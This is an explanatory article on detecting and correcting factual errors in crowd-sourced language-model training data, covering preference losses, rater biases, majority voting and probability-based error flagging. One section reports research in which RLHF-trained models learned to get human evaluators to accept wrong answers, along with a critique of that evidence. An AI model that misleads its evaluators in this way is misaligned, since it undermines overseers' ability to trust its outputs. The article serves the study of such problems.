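# Finding and Correcting Factual Errors in Crowd-Sourced Training Answers for Language Models

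## Crowd-sourced answers and the kinds of error in them

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. This makes the model fluent and gives it a good deal of general knowledge, but it does not teach the model to answer questions the way users want. Developers therefore train it further on a much smaller collection of data from people who show what a good answer looks like by writing answers, rating them, and ranking several answers to the same prompt. These people may be contractors, volunteers or subject specialists, and they number from a few dozen to many thousands.

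Crowd workers write some false answers and also prefer some false answers when comparing them. Fact-checking tens of thousands of answers in full is rarely practical, so correction usually begins with a person or a program flagging the examples that most deserve a check. A flagged example may still be correct. The checker should then look for different errors depending on how the crowd's work is used in training, because a false sentence and a mistaken preference do different damage.

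### How a crowd's work enters training

The simplest kind of crowd-sourced data is a demonstration, a prompt with one answer that the model learns to imitate. Training makes the model more likely to produce each successive word of the answer, whether a date in it is right or wrong. A rating is a person's score for a single answer, such as one to five for quality. Developers can use ratings to discard poor answers or to choose which ones to use as demonstrations. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected.

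*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used demonstrations and preference pairs to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors, of whom OpenAI hired about 40, ranked between four and nine answers from OpenAI's models. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. If a contractor ranks a false answer first out of nine, that one mistake makes it the chosen answer in eight pairs.

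The pairs train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, the score r. For each pair the training procedure computes a penalty, or loss:

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It converts the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score into the probability that a rater would pick the chosen answer. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. It is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher (probability 0.88) and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower (probability 0.12). Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss.

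This formula is based on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write out in full in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The model gives the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another, so it allows for raters who disagree or make mistakes. But it doesn't account for whether an answer is true. If 70 raters out of 100 pick a false answer over a true one, the score difference that minimises the loss is log(70/30), about 0.85, in favour of the false answer. A mistake shared by most raters therefore reverses the ranking, while mistakes by a minority only narrow the gap between the scores.

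OpenAI then used the score as the reward in reinforcement learning. The language model produced answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for differing too much from the version trained on demonstrations.

A shorter method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes as simpler to implement and more stable to train. DPO trains the language model itself on the preference pairs, using the loss above but replacing each score with a scaled logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the model in training and its probability under a fixed reference model. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely, and pairs that the model currently ranks in the opposite order have the most influence. If the model already favours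 the true answer, a wrong label therefore has more influence on it than a correct label would.

### OpenAssistant

OpenAssistant was a volunteer project that the German non-profit LAION hosted and that has since closed. It makes a good case because people wrote nearly all of its answers and because its rules on truth are public. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, divide the collection into five steps:

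1. A volunteer writes a prompt, which may become the start of a conversation.
2. Other volunteers label the prompt for spam, breaches of the guidelines, and quality.
3. Volunteers add replies, playing either the assistant or the person who asks.
4. Others label the replies in the same way.
5. Volunteers who see two or more assistant replies to the same message rank them in order of preference.

Over 13,500 volunteers took part. They wrote all but 8,576 of the 161,443 messages, and machines generated the rest. The messages are in 35 languages and include 69,614 assistant replies, and the volunteers gave 461,292 quality ratings. Because one message can have several replies, the conversations branch like trees. Only 10,968 of the 66,497 trees are complete, but these hold 92,365 messages, more than half the total. A small number of very active users wrote a significant share of the data, so one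 person's careless habit can recur in many messages.

The rankings supplied preference pairs for reward models and, for at least one model, determined which answers became demonstrations. Kilcher and colleagues trained a version of Falcon-40B, an openly available language model, only on the top-ranked conversation threads. A false answer at the top of a ranking could therefore affect the model through both the reward model and the demonstrations. To merge the rankings of several volunteers, the project used a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule that fixes the strongest majority preferences first and skips any weaker one that would contradict them. This resolves disagreements between volunteers but cannot correct an error they share.

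LAION's *Guidelines* told volunteers who wrote as the assistant to present only information that credible sources had verified, unless the prompt asked for something else, and to tell the user if anything was unverified. Raters were to research whether a reply was accurate and skip it if they could not determine its validity. The instruction to skip also appears on LAION's page introducing the rating task, *Classifying an assistant reply*. Volunteers who ranked replies were to place one that admitted to not knowing the answer below a correct reply but above an incorrect one.

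Under this last rule, a true answer outranks a false one, however well the false one reads. The rest of the guidelines make this slightly less clear. LAION put factual accuracy and helpfulness first together, without weighing one against the other, and told rankers to penalise poor formatting and missing caveats, so a bare correct answer can be marked down. The rankings also depend on raters following the rules, and they often don't.

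Raters also judged accuracy as part of broader questions. Kilcher and colleagues list scales including quality, creativity, humour, helpfulness, violence and rudeness, but none specifically for factual accuracy. One yes-or-no question in the guidelines covered both replies that failed to engage with the request and replies with incorrect information. So anyone searching the ratings for factual errors cannot tell from a low score whether the rater found a false statement or just a dull reply.

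Later collections used stricter procedures. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, count OpenAssistant among the early collections with low-quality data, which they attribute partly to its limited quality controls. Their own collection, made for NVIDIA, has 40,476 preference pairs from more than 6,400 annotators. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from "much better" to "much worse", with a separate option for "Neither response is valid". Annotators could search the web to check claims but could not use language models.

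Wang and colleagues then removed every pair that any annotator had marked as having no valid answer. For each remaining pair, they kept the three most similar judgments and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. These filters remove much of the noise, but a pair on which all the annotators believed the same false answer would pass every filter and be labeled with a strong preference.

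### Content errors and label errors

An invented example shows what can go wrong in a small batch of data. The prompt "Who was the second woman to win the Nobel Prize in Physics?" receives three answers.

Answer A is a polished account in which the second woman to win the prize, after Marie Curie in 1903, was Dorothy Hodgkin, who received it in 1964 for using X-rays to work out the structure of important molecules. Answer B is just "It was Maria Goeppert Mayer" and the date 1963. Answer C gives Lise Meitner and the date 1944. The raters prefer A to both B and C.

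B is right. *Phys.org*'s list, *Women winners of scientific Nobels throughout history* (2018), has three names under physics: Marie Curie in 1903, Maria Goeppert-Mayer in 1963 and Donna Strickland in 2018. It lists Hodgkin under chemistry, with the right year, and doesn't list Meitner under either physics or chemistry. A is dangerous because it is nearly right. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Nobel Women* recounts that two women won in consecutive years, one in physics and one in chemistry, after a long stretch in which the Curies were the only women to win in either field. A rater who vaguely remembers that a woman won a science prize in the early sixties will find that A fits.

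A content error is a false statement in the text of an answer. Answers A and C each contain one, but B doesn't. A label error is a rating or preference that marks the worse answer as the better one. Raters made a label error when they chose A over B. Their choice of A over C differs because both answers are false and the rules on truth give no reason to prefer either. The table shows these two pairs and two variants.

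| Chosen | Rejected | Content error | Label error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | in the chosen answer | yes |
| A | C | in both answers | none on grounds of truth |
| B | A | in the rejected answer | no |
| A true remark that does not answer the question | B | none | yes |

The third row has a content error but a correct label. It is still good training data, because a preference pair needs a worse answer and a false answer can be that. The same text would do harm as a demonstration, so a checker who finds a false statement has to consider how the answer is used before deciding that the example needs repair. In the fourth row only the label is wrong, for instance if raters prefer the remark that a Swedish academy awards the prize, and fact-checking both texts would not reveal the error.

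A correct label does not protect the model in the second row, because training on the pair still makes A more likely or raises its score. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers would only promote Meitner in place of Hodgkin.

The Nobel records determine whether A is false, but whether a preference is wrong depends on what the raters were told to prefer, and projects differ on this. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Where these aims conflict, the same choice could follow one set of instructions and break the other. Under LAION's ranking rule, preferring A to B is a clear mistake.

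Longer answers make labels harder to judge. Suppose one answer has nine useful true statements and one wrong year, while a shorter answer is entirely true but leaves out most of what the user needed. The first clearly contains a content error, but whether it is the worse answer is debatable, and LAION's rules don't specify how much one wrong year should count. A checker can settle content errors one statement at a time, but judging a preference requires comparing two whole answers.

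### Hard cases

The Nobel example is easy because the statement is a matter of record and the record is short. For messier text, *AutoData* (2026), a paper on selecting documents for the first stage of training, provides a working definition. Its instructions to Google's Gemini-3-flash-preview, the model that annotated errors, define an error as a verifiable statement, such as a date, number, name, event or attribution, that the model is confident is incorrect. Opinions, vague generalisations, faults of style and bad reasoning from correct facts do not count. The model had to quote the exact words at fault.

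These instructions treated false alarms as worse than misses and told the model to list nothing when uncertain. That is a sensible policy for flagging, but it should not be part of the definition of an error, because a false statement is still false when nobody is confident enough to flag it.

**A claim that was true when written.** Scientific American's *The Last Woman to Win a Physics Nobel* calls Goeppert Mayer the last woman to win the prize. That was correct until October 2018, when Strickland became the third, as Physics Today's *The second woman to win the physics Nobel* (2018) notes. *AutoData* leaves out statements that were once true unless they are clearly wrong today, as this one is. That seems the right rule for training data, because a model that learns the sentence will repeat it to users in the present tense. An undated "last woman to win" is therefore a content error now,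 whatever its author knew, though it would still be true with a date attached ("as of 2017"). B's claim does not have this problem, because later winners don't change who was second.

Jocelyn Bell Burnell played a major part in the discovery of pulsars but did not share the 1974 Nobel Prize in Physics. The claim that she should have shared it is a value judgment, so including it in an answer is not a content error. LAION told writers to handle such cases by giving at least two common viewpoints when a user asked for an opinion. When competent sources disagree about a fact, a checker cannot call either side false. But an answer that presents one side as settled also makes a claim about the state of the evidence, which can be checked and can be wrong.

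An answer can mislead by omission even when everything it states is true. Goeppert Mayer shared the 1963 prize with J. Hans D. Jensen and Eugene Wigner, as Argonne National Laboratory's *Maria Goeppert Mayer* records, and her share was one quarter. An answer that credits her with the prize without mentioning the others contains no false statement, though "She won it alone" would be false. Answer B also omits the sharing, but this is harmless because the question only asked who she was. If the question had been who won in 1963, the same omission would mislead, and raters who preferred that answer to a complete one would be making a label error. LAION's guidelines barred writers from hiding facts to support a narrative, which is a rule about the quality of the whole answer. Treating omissions as faults of that kind, and reserving "content error" for false statements, avoids counting every answer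 as erroneous simply because it leaves something out.

**A false premise in the prompt.** Suppose the user asks why Dorothy Hodgkin won the physics prize in 1964. OpenAssistant's supervised training taught models to predict only the replies, so the false premise in the prompt is not a problem by itself. But a reply that begins "She won it for her work with X-rays" accepts the premise, because "it" refers to a physics prize that she never received. This is a content error even though the reply never mentions physics, and a checker who reads the reply without the prompt will miss it. Models have trouble with such prompts too, and Ouyang and colleagues list the failure to detect false premises among InstructGPT's simple mistakes. A demonstration should correct the user and say that Hodgkin's prize was for chemistry.

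**A hedged falsehood.** A writer might answer, "I think it was Dorothy Hodgkin, in 1964, but I am not certain." The writer may be honest about the doubt, but the name is still wrong, and a model that imitates the sentence learns the name along with the hedge. Hedges are not among the exclusions in *AutoData* either. It is best to count this as a content error and let the hedge affect the ranking, where it might reasonably lift the answer above A. How far to lift it is unclear, because LAION's rule covers a reply that admits to not knowing and a reply that is incorrect, and this one is both. A report of someone else's belief is different. "Many people assume it was Hodgkin" could be true, and checking it means finding out what people assume.

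## Why crowd raters miss factual errors

A rater who doesn't know who won the physics prize might approve answer A, the polished account that gives it to Dorothy Hodgkin. Another could look it up but has only two minutes for the task. The confident prose might convince a third, and a fourth might have no real opinion and pick an answer only because the form requires a choice. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, lists similar causes: knowledge gaps, limited resources and cognitive biases. Telling the causes apart matters because paying for more time helps a rater who would use it to look things up but does little for one who already feels sure. The causes also overlap, since a hurried rater relies more on how an answer sounds.

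### Too little knowledge or time

Raters can't spot some errors without training in the subject. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a prompt about finding a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n, a number whose successive powers run through the whole group. One answer recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for listing prime numbers that does not find generators. A rater who has never studied number theory sees a famous name and an explanation that sounds relevant. A web search would help only if the rater understood the results.

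Crowd raters may have too little time to look up even simple facts, such as a Nobel date. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Raters earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay came to over £13 an hour, so the typical rater finished a pair in less than 2 minutes 46 seconds. In that time, they had to read the prompt and both answers and check each answer for at least seven kinds of error, only one of which was factual. A separate group, who gave only an overall score, earned half as much per pair and so typically took less than 1 minute 23 seconds.

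Raters also let errors through when the evidence is in front of them. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied four collections of summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to a source document. They had five language models score each sentence separately, then combined the scores for each summary by taking either the minimum or the mean. The minimum applies the strict rule that one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. If one sentence out of three is wrong, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67. The human labels followed the mean more closely than the minimum for all five models on two collections, and for three of the five models on the other two.

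A manual check supported this. It covered summaries that raters had passed even though all five models flagged at least one sentence, and 61 of the 78 flagged sentences proved unfaithful. The raters seem to have passed summaries that were mostly right. Zhang, Feng and Zhou suggest that checking every sentence is mentally demanding, but they did not vary the time available, so the raters may instead have understood "faithful" more loosely. The labels also show only whether a summary agrees with its source document, which could itself be wrong.

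### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues ran two experiments with raters from Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. The first used 900 answers, which were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group marked them for ten types of error: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, exceeding a chatbot's role, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, wrong formatting, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresenting the prompt, and self-contradiction. Another group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

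The researchers then fitted a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. This could mean the people giving scores didn't notice the factual errors or didn't much mind them. Raters also agreed less on factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than on refusals (0.94).

As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed an answer under the wrong prompt. Raters rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, although changing the prompt doesn't change whether a statement is true. A poor first impression seems to have affected their judgment of accuracy. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues repeat a finding that a person's rating of correctness agrees almost perfectly with the same person's rating of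 overall quality. This may mean that raters care a great deal about truth, but a single overall impression could also have shaped both ratings.

In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of wording directly by adding a hidden instruction to the prompt. It told the model to sound cautious and uncertain, to sound assertive and knowledgeable, or to use simple or complex language. Five models produced 1,500 answers in all. Because the instructions might change how many errors the answers really contained, the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

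| Hidden instruction | According to the crowd | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound assertive and knowledgeable | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowd found too few errors in every row. Raters thought the cautious answers had the most errors and the assertive ones the fewest, but the researchers found errors about twice as often in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Complex language made little difference to the crowd's estimates.

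The figures rest on only about 60 answers per instruction, and the researchers admit that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased. The models date from 2023, and newer ones make different mistakes. Still, the experiment is mainly about how people read, and a few doubtful cases could not explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

Assertive answers also received higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68), though people may see better answers as more assertive. When the same people checked for specific errors before giving an overall score, almost every type of error was more strongly linked to the score. Putting a question about accuracy first on the form should therefore give accuracy more weight, although it won't help a rater who misses the error.

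### Answers trained on raters' approval

If a reward model learns from people who trust confident prose, training a language model to score higher could produce more confident prose, whether or not it is true. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

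In a reading task, 35 paid freelancers, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, each saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to choose an answer and earned twice as much if it was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests on it.

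Wen and colleagues ran the reading task with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar question-and-argument pairs and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. With the first, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before reinforcement learning and 65.1% after it. With the second, the acceptance rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The share of wrong programs accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The language models' accuracy barely changed. Evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after reinforcement learning, and spent slightly longer on the later programs, so lack of effort does not explain the rise.

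Even in the starting figures, these evaluators accepted nearly half of the wrong answers, little better than guessing between two options, although they had the passage in front of them. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), far too much to read closely in three minutes. People without a time limit had determined the correct answers, so time seems to have been a bigger obstacle here than knowledge.

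The evidence for the rise after training is weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the stories very short. They used GPT-4o to compare the cut and full versions, and in about 86–88% of examples too little remained to determine the answer. The reward model received none of the story. The language model could therefore earn a higher score with answers that sounded right, but it had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

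They re-ran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, the full stories and some smaller changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training. When they shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They report that Wen and colleagues defend the limited information as part of a realistic design.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so its acceptance rates remain valid measurements of how those evaluators judged those answers. However, they are weak evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading. The models were also small and are now well out of date.

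### Judgments that raters do not hold firmly

Psychologists have asked people to choose between two faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the other, and then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the same kind of swap on raters, and also corrupted labels on purpose to see how reward models cope.

Fifty people from Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After four of those comparisons, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice, and they were asked to justify it. They noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

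In 42 cases (21%), participants defended the content of the answer they had rejected. For a question about why Lucifer is called the morning star, one participant chose an answer that connected the name with the planet Venus. The next page instead showed an answer in which Lucifer is itself a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". In another 69 cases (34.5%), the reasons fitted the answer the participant had actually chosen, so they still remembered something of their choice. The other 71 justifications, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to match to either answer.

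The experiment does not show that 91% of the judgments were arbitrary, because the page showed only one answer and some people may have noticed the swap without objecting. Real rating sites do not swap answers, so the experiment also does not measure how many labels are wrong. But the participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance, so many of these preferences were probably weak to begin with.

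Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions even when they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that the same happens when people rate chatbot answers. After removing the most inconsistent raters from a dataset on harmful content, they found that the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. But judging harm depends on values, and they accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

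On factual questions, the problem should be worst when raters must choose without knowing the answer or having time to check it. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that adding an "I don't know" option to a survey changes the results dramatically. LAION's instruction to skip replies that a rater cannot verify is therefore a sensible precaution, if raters follow it.

### Adding more raters

The obvious remedy is to ask several people and accept the majority verdict. Suppose each rater identifies the better answer with probability p, independently of the others. Three raters reach the right verdict if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

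p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If p is 0.7, this is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, so three raters do better than one. For any odd number n, the calculation adds up the chances of every possible correct majority:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for every k greater than n/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n. Adding raters makes the verdict more likely to be correct when p is above one half and less likely when p is below one half, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem.

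| Raters | Each right 70% of the time, independently | Each right 40% of the time, independently | Each right 70% on average, with shared misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% | 75.7% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 31.7% | 78.0% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 24.7% | 79.8% |

The last column is probably closest to real crowds. In it, each rater is right 85% of the time on four questions out of five, but only 10% of the time on the fifth because of a common misconception. Each rater's average accuracy is still 70%, since 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.70. But the majority's accuracy never exceeds 80%, however many raters join, because adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong on questions where the misconception is common.

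Unanimous votes also become less reliable. If three independent raters are each right 70% of the time, about 7% of their unanimous verdicts are wrong. With the shared misconceptions in the last column, about 23% are wrong.

A confident style can mislead all the raters at once, as a shared misconception can, because they all read the same sentence. Hosking and colleagues combined the verdicts of four raters per answer in their first experiment and used a similar arrangement in the second, yet the crowd missed most of the errors in assertive answers. At the worst rates of accepting wrong answers that Wen and colleagues measured, voting would do worse than a single evaluator. If each evaluator independently had a 65.1% chance of accepting any given wrong answer, a majority of three would accept 72% of wrong answers.

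More raters therefore help with random slips, but shared errors call for different raters or better evidence. Hosking and colleagues suggest using a selected pool of trained raters with incentives to be accurate, or combining votes more carefully. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry model for how closely a rater's feedback is expected to match that person's true preferences, and reports that the resulting models value factuality more than those from existing methods do. But this requires first estimating each rater's reliability, and measuring it by agreement with the majority would reward raters who share the majority's misconceptions.

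### Disagreement without a mistake

A rater who disagrees with the others has not necessarily made a mistake. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues examined two preference datasets with several raters per pair. On 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, raters preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories.

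| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
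| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False, broken or otherwise faulty answers | 14% | 24% |

A pair can have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The samples were small, and the researchers agreed only moderately when they classified the same pairs independently. Even so, length alone came up more often than errors in both datasets. One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters could reasonably prefer either the 356-word answer or the 53-word one.

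The error category includes broken output as well as false statements, and raters who all notice an error may still disagree about how much it matters. Treating every disputed pair as a likely factual error will therefore be wrong most of the time. Taking the majority's side is also a problem, because Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on majority labels favoured one answer about as strongly on disputed pairs as on pairs where raters agreed.

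Suppose four raters prefer the polished answer about Hodgkin and a fifth prefers "It was Maria Goeppert Mayer". The fifth may know who won the prize, or may just like short answers. The vote is the same in both cases, and a filter like the one for HelpSteer3-Preference, which keeps the three most similar judgments, would drop the fifth rater's. To find out whether the fifth rater spotted an error, someone has to ask for the rater's reason or look up the prize.

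## Flagging by a model's own uncertainty

A language model can assign a probability to any text, including an answer that a volunteer wrote, by computing how likely each token is given the prompt and the tokens before it. Flagging by uncertainty assumes that false answers get lower probabilities than true ones. This is plausible because a well-known fact usually appears on many pages of the model's training data, while mistakes about it vary from page to page. If the assumption holds, a program can rank tens of thousands of answers without looking anything up, and people can check the least probable ones first.

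The program can read the probabilities while a model trains on the crowd's answers, or it can have a trained model answer the same prompts and compare the new answers with the stored ones.

### How closely probability follows truth

In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested the premise on twelve recent open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, each before and after its training as a chatbot. The models had to separate short true statements from short false ones, on six topics and in eight languages. The researchers reported AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement looks more credible than a randomly chosen false one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

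Perplexity, which is high when a text's tokens are improbable on average, scored 0.72 in English, meaning that the false statement had the lower perplexity in about 28% of comparisons. The average score across all eight languages was 0.64, and the score for Hindi was 0.56. False statements therefore tend to have higher perplexity, at least for single facts in English.

It isn't stronger partly because probability also depends on wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) worked partly with OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public, and found that a statement's perplexity closely tracked how often its word sequences occurred in that text. They then added typos, reversed the word order as Yoda does in *Star Wars*, or translated the statements into French and Spanish. These changes didn't affect whether a statement was true, but they raised perplexity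 and made true and false statements harder to tell apart. A volunteer's correct answer in clumsy English may therefore look more suspect than a fluent false one, which means polished writing can mislead this check as well as raters.

Srey and colleagues tried to cancel out the effect of wording by computing each statement's probability twice, once after text announcing a true statement and once after text announcing a false one, and taking the difference. Odd phrasing should lower both probabilities by a similar amount, so subtracting should remove most of its effect. AUROC rose to 0.78 in English and 0.69 on average. It was lower for models with chatbot training, so the version of a model without that training is probably better for flagging.

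Errors in longer answers are harder to flag with perplexity, because it averages over the whole passage and one wrong name among two hundred fluent words barely changes it. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compared the perplexity of generated passages on science topics with their factual accuracy and found that low perplexity did not predict high accuracy.

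### Four scores from a training run

Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023), in *DONKII*, looked for errors in demonstrations by recording token probabilities during training. The idea came from work on classifiers, where researchers call such records training dynamics. A model passes over its training data several times, and with each pass, or epoch, it reproduces the stored answers more readily, including false ones. A false answer may therefore have low token probabilities only in the early epochs, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues averaged each of their four scores over all epochs. A higher score means a more suspect answer.

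- **Perplexity** is exp(−(1/L) Σ log p), where p is the probability of each token and L is the number of tokens. An answer whose tokens all have probability 0.5 has a perplexity of 2.
- **Average probability** is the mean of the token probabilities with a minus sign in front, so that improbable answers score higher.
- **Minimum probability** uses only the least probable token in each epoch, again with a minus sign.
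- **Area under the margin** takes, for each token, the probability of the strongest rival token minus the probability of the token in the stored answer, and averages these differences.

Suppose a model trains for two epochs on two answers of four tokens each. One answer is false because its third token is a wrong name. The model assigns the false answer's tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9 in the first epoch and 0.95, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.95 in the second. The other answer is true but oddly phrased, and each of its tokens has a probability of 0.6 in both epochs.

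For the false answer, the mean probability is 0.675 in the first epoch and 0.80 in the second, which gives a score of −0.74. The minimum probability is 0.1 in the first epoch and 0.4 in the second, which gives a score of −0.25. For the true answer, both scores are −0.60.

| Score | False answer | True, oddly phrased answer | Flagged first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.65 | 1.67 | true answer, narrowly |
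| Average probability | −0.74 | −0.60 | true answer |
| Minimum probability | −0.25 | −0.60 | false answer |
| Area under the margin | −0.48 | −0.20 | true answer |

The margin figures assume that a single rival token takes all the remaining probability. If the true answer's remaining 0.4 is instead spread over many synonyms, none with more than 0.1, its score falls to −0.50 and the false answer ranks first. The margin can thus distinguish a token with one strong competitor, such as the right name, from a token that is one of many possible phrasings.

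Only the minimum score clearly picks out the false answer, because the other three dilute the wrong name with the predictable words around it. But a rare word in a true answer, such as the surname Goeppert, can also produce a low minimum score.

### Results on real and planted errors

Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested the scores on three collections. Public Pool of Prompts and Super-Natural Instructions turn older language datasets into prompts with answers, while an OpenAI model wrote the prompts and answers in Alpaca. None closely resembles OpenAssistant, and their answers are short, averaging 9, 6 and 44 words respectively.

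The researchers planted errors in Public Pool of Prompts by emptying some answers, swapping others between prompts, replacing some with a weak model's output, and cutting some prompts in half. The errors in Super-Natural Instructions occurred naturally. Its contributors had fixed them during peer review, and three experts confirmed them. For Alpaca, three of the researchers compared original examples with similar ones from a volunteer-corrected version and kept the pairs where all three agreed that one example was clearly better.

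They measured each ranking by its average precision. For each real error, precision is the share of errors among the examples from the most suspect down to and including that one. Average precision is the mean of those shares. A list of four with errors in first and fourth place scores (1/1 + 2/4)/2, or 75%. A random ranking of a large collection scores about the share of errors in the collection.

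Average probability gave the best result on all three collections. The table shows its results for the model size that did best on each collection and for the 220-million-parameter size that Weber-Genzel and colleagues recommend starting with.

| Collection | Errors | Flawed and sound examples | Random ranking | Best model size | Recommended size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Pool of Prompts | planted | 12,237 and 12,237 | 50.0 | 84.3 | 81.7 |
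| Super-Natural Instructions | natural | 585 and 1,088 | 34.9 | 48.1 | 42.4 |
| Alpaca | natural | 146 and 173 | 45.1 | 55.4 | 51.9 |

The large gain is on planted errors, such as empty answers or answers to a different question, which are much easier to spot than a wrong date. On natural errors, the recommended size beats a random ranking by only about 7 points.

The column for the best size also somewhat overstates performance, because choosing the best size requires knowing where the errors are. On Super-Natural Instructions, average probability with the smallest model scored 30.3, worse than random, and the other three scores were below random at every size. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) describes the same difficulty for classifiers, where a detector has settings to tune but no known errors to tune them on. Checking a sample by hand first would help someone with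 a new collection see which score finds the errors in it.

Averaging over epochs helped a little. Using only the last epoch lowered the best results by 1.2 to 3.9 points. Combining scores across examples may help more where errors share a source. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked whole tasks in Super-Natural Instructions by the median perplexity of their examples, average precision reached 69.3, though they give no random baseline for that test. Ranking contributors the same way might identify a volunteer with a careless habit, but *DONKII* does not test this.

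These totals cover errors of every kind. The researchers sorted what they found into six categories, and Alpaca had examples of five.

| Category in Alpaca | Errors | Random ranking | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge and mathematics | 14 | 29.8 | 55.7 |
| Incorrect output, such as an empty answer or one that ignores the instruction | 13 | 37.0 | 62.6 |
| Underspecified input, where the prompt leaves out something necessary | 13 | 48.0 | 72.2 |
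| Prompts that need an image, a table or web access | 29 | 50.9 | 61.5 |
| Noise, such as leftover technical text | 77 | 48.4 | 49.8 |

The sixth category, corrupted formatting, appeared in Super-Natural Instructions, where average probability barely beat a random ranking.

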